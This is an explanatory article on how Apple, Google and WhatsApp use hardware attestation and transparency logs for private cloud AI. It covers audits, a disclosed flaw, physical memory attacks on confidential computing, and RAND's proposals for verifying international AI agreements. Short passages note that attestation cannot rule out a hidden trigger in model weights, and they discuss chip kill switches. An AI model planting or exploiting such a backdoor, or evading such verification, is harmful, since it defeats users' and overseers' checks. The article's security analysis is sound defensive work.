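Anyone who has saved an old head, the hash that summarises the log up to that point, can recalculate the chain and discover whether Apple has altered an earlier entry. In practice, logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so a device needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million. The log's operator could still show different versions to different people, who would find out only by comparing heads.

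Apple promises to publish the binaries of each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it has already replaced that release. Phones can use the release in the meantime, so malicious software could handle requests for weeks before an outsider could examine it. But Apple could not remove the log entry unnoticed, so researchers would eventually have either the malicious binary or an entry with no published binary.

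Apple also left out the usual tools for controlling a server remotely. Its servers have no remote login, debugging mode or general-purpose logging, and they cannot load extra code while running. This removes the most obvious routes for a hidden command, and researchers can search the published binaries for any that remain.

The phone cannot check the chip that signs the report, because that chip is the root of trust. Apple tries to compensate with physical checks. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre. An observer from outside the company monitors the process, and the server gets its certificate only afterwards.

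Apple has also commissioned independent audits of its controls over this process. However, most people outside Apple and its business customers may read the latest audit only if they agree not to rely on it.

### What outsiders can read and run

Private Cloud Compute is not open source. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple publishes the source code of some key components under a licence that permits analysis but limits other uses. These components include the code that creates and checks attestation reports, the program on the user's device that enforces the comparison with the log, and a filter that restricts which records can leave a server.

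For the rest of the code, researchers have only binaries. Apple supplies unencrypted copies of its security chip's firmware and the program that starts the server, which makes them easier to study. But outsiders can't recreate the binaries with a reproducible build, because they lack most of the source.

Researchers can also download a release of the server software and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. They can modify the software, watch what it does and check the log's consistency. The research kit uses demonstration models, so it does little to show whether Apple's production models contain a trigger.

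Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher named Drinor found with this kit in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could have redirected records of its activity to another machine. A function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty, which anyone could have seen in the source code Apple had published.

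Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery and fixed the flaw in a new release. Apple says in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* that an attacker in a "privileged network position" may have been able to leak sensitive information. A phone's check would not have exposed the flaw before the fix, because the faulty program was part of the software in the log.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

Apple began to extend the service to Google's data centres in June 2026, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The new servers use Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. They rely on confidential computing, hardware features that isolate a program and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read it.

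Apple no longer makes all the hardware, so it has added two safeguards. Any component that could leak user data must have its software attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor cannot fake the result alone. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service, so an attacker cannot secretly add a machine.

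Some of the new software is more open than Apple's original system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software, which runs beneath the protected virtual machines. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

The service began as a preview, and Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is still running its own servers in parallel. Apple also asks users for permission before a feature sends their data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

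### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models for phones. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing it in 2025. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), shows that Google uses attestation quite differently from Apple.

In the version the consultants reviewed, the phone encrypted its data with a key built into its software and did not compare the server's attestation report with a public log. Google's internal systems let a server use the matching secret key only after checking its report. This protects well against a rogue administrator. But Google as a whole could authorise a modified server that copied users' data, and the consultants thought it unavoidable that Google "ultimately has this power".

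They reasoned that some chip has to process the data in readable form, and that the chip's designer could add a way to extract the data. In theory, fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by calculating on data that stays encrypted. Several independent companies could also split the calculation so that none of them saw the data. Both methods can handle simple tasks, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

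The consultants found weaknesses that could let an attacker overload parts of the system or, under particular conditions, work out who had sent a request. They rated these risks low. The consultants depended on Google for some of their evidence, much as the British inspectors had depended on Huawei. They lacked permission to look at crash records themselves, so Google's staff crashed three programs during a screen-sharing session to show that no copy of the memory remained. The review did not cover AMD's hardware protection.

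Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September 2026 the company published a tamper-proof public record of its server software, an updated technical description and the results of an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

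Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory that would let an assistant keep information between sessions. Google would store the information encrypted, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. Google would be unable to read the information but could still delete it or close the service, and users would lose more in a shutdown than they do now.

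### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages. Meta says this does not give it access to the messages. The system uses confidential computing from AMD and Nvidia. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) notes that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains the transparency logs. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help to rewrite the logs or show a false version of them.

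Meta commissioned two audits, which together listed 49 problems according to Heise's *Writing Help*, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. The second firm rated eight of its findings high severity, as listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Several would have made a valid attestation report misleading, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how:

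- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load harmful code without changing the report.
- The app accepted the firmware's own statement of which security updates it had. Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date.
- The reports contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely.

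Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that such a system can protect users, but only if its developers get hundreds of details right. In April 2026 the firm also wrote that outsiders still struggled to fully reproduce the software images, a step they need to verify the system independently.

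Meta appears to be expanding its use of Private Processing. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that a WhatsApp AI mode based on it launched on 13 May 2026.

| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation report | The user's device | Google's systems in 2025, with checks by users' devices announced in 2026 | The WhatsApp app |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
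| Whose chips the user must trust | Apple's, or Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's in Google's data centres | AMD's and Google's | AMD's and Nvidia's |

In all three services, the company that runs the service also writes the phone software that does the checking, or sets the rules that software follows. So a user worried about a hidden change on the server also has to consider updates to the phone.

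### What a valid attestation report leaves open

Attestation can show what software a hosted service is running, which source code and a reproducible build cannot. A reproducible build connects the source to a binary, and attestation connects that binary to a running machine. If the vendor of a hosted hospital assistant offered both, the hospital could confirm that the server receiving its questions ran the code its reviewers had read, and not another version the vendor had secretly substituted.

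But the reviewed code could contain the three-line licence check, and the server's measurements would still match the log. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) states that attestation "does not guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors". A measurement can also cover the model's weights, but it cannot rule out a trigger in them, and neither can a signature.

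Attestation also cannot keep a service running. A vendor can still suspend it or stop approving software for its servers, and a company that hosts the machines can cut their power. The anonymity in these systems offers only limited protection against being singled out. In the Google system that NCC Group reviewed, the server handling a question did not receive the identity of the phone that had sent it, but another server received the phone's certificate before allowing the phone to connect. Google could also revoke such certificates. A hospital with a paid account would be even easier to identify.

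### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing. Each attack used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker needs physical access to the server, which the data centre's owner has.

| Attack | Hardware attacked | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | A device costing under $50 could redirect memory access and defeat the protection |
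| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Equipment costing under $1,000 could recover a key used to sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with newer DDR5 memory | Similar equipment could recover secret keys, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs |

An attacker who steals a signing key from one machine can forge a report stating that any computer is a genuine protected server running the approved software. A customer who checks only the signature will believe the report.

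Intel and AMD replied that they had not promised protection against this type of physical attack, and advised customers to protect their servers physically. Nvidia also said physical security could reduce the risk. This advice is reasonable for a company worried about intruders in its own building, but much less helpful to a customer who wants protection from the company that owns the building, which is one of the main reasons to use confidential computing.

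Some attacks do not need physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone who controlled the host software interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD issued updates to fix it.

The researchers did not demonstrate the 2025 attacks on Apple's own chips, but Apple now also uses Intel's protection in Google's data centres. Apple's list of approved hardware would help there, because a forged report would have to come from a machine on the list. Meta also had to restrict which processors WhatsApp would trust, according to Trail of Bits. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, has argued that confidential computing must be combined with other measures, such as supply-chain checks, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

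### Checking AI work between rival states

The same problem would arise, with much more at stake, if two rival governments agreed that nobody may widely deploy a powerful AI model before it has passed certain safety tests. Each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models, and neither would accept the other's chips as a root of trust. China's questions about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 show how quickly that objection would come up.

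Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the other side says it is, and that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The researchers propose six largely independent ways of gathering evidence:

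| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
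| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence services | Each state gathers its own evidence | Third parties find it hard to verify |

With network taps and sensors, inspectors don't have to trust the chips they are inspecting. For example, if they estimate from power meters that a data centre did 100 units of computation in a month, and its owner has declared jobs that account for only 70, the owner has to explain the other 30. Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides had secured, to check that the owner described them honestly.

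Another proposal is to make chips easier to verify. An inspector would scan a finished chip and compare its physical layout with the published design, much as Debian's rebuilders compare a binary with its source. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with developing carefully vetted, open-source designs for a chip's security features.

They think states could eventually become confident in such checks. For now, they expect that a determined cheat could get around both the chip features and the external devices, while the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Their proposals cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. A state could plant a trigger in a finished model, as ProjectDiscovery did, with far less computing than that.

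A small experiment has tested one part of this, the evaluation of a model by people who don't trust its owner. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used cryptography to protect both the confidential test questions and Google's weights. Checking a rival state's data centres would be far harder, but it would need the same kind of two-way secrecy.

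Some of the proposed mechanisms could also enforce an agreement, for instance by stopping chips doing forbidden work. That would put a disclosed kill switch in each country's data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could use the switch alone.
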